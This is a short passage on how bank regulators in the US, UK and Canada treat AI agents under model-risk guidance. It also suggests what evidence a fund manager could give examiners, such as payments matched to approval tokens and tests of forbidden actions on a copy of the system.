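US banks have less guidance specific to agents. From 2011 they relied on SR 11-7, which called for models to be validated by staff independent of the developers. Ren and colleagues report that SR 26-2 replaced it on 17 April 2026. The new guidance excludes generative and agentic AI from its scope, describing both as novel and rapidly evolving. Banks must still manage the risks through their wider risk frameworks, and they can still apply the principle of independent validation to their agents. British model-risk principles cover AI models that inform business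 decisions, and Canada's revised guideline will explicitly include AI from May 2027.

None of the supervisory texts that Ren and colleagues reviewed prescribes a format for an agent's records or explains how an examiner should test an agent's account of its decisions. The fund manager therefore has to choose its own evidence. Two good options are the month's bank payments matched to approval tokens and a count of how many people it takes to cause each costly outcome. An examiner can check the payments against the bank's records and test the count by attempting the forbidden actions on a copy of the system.
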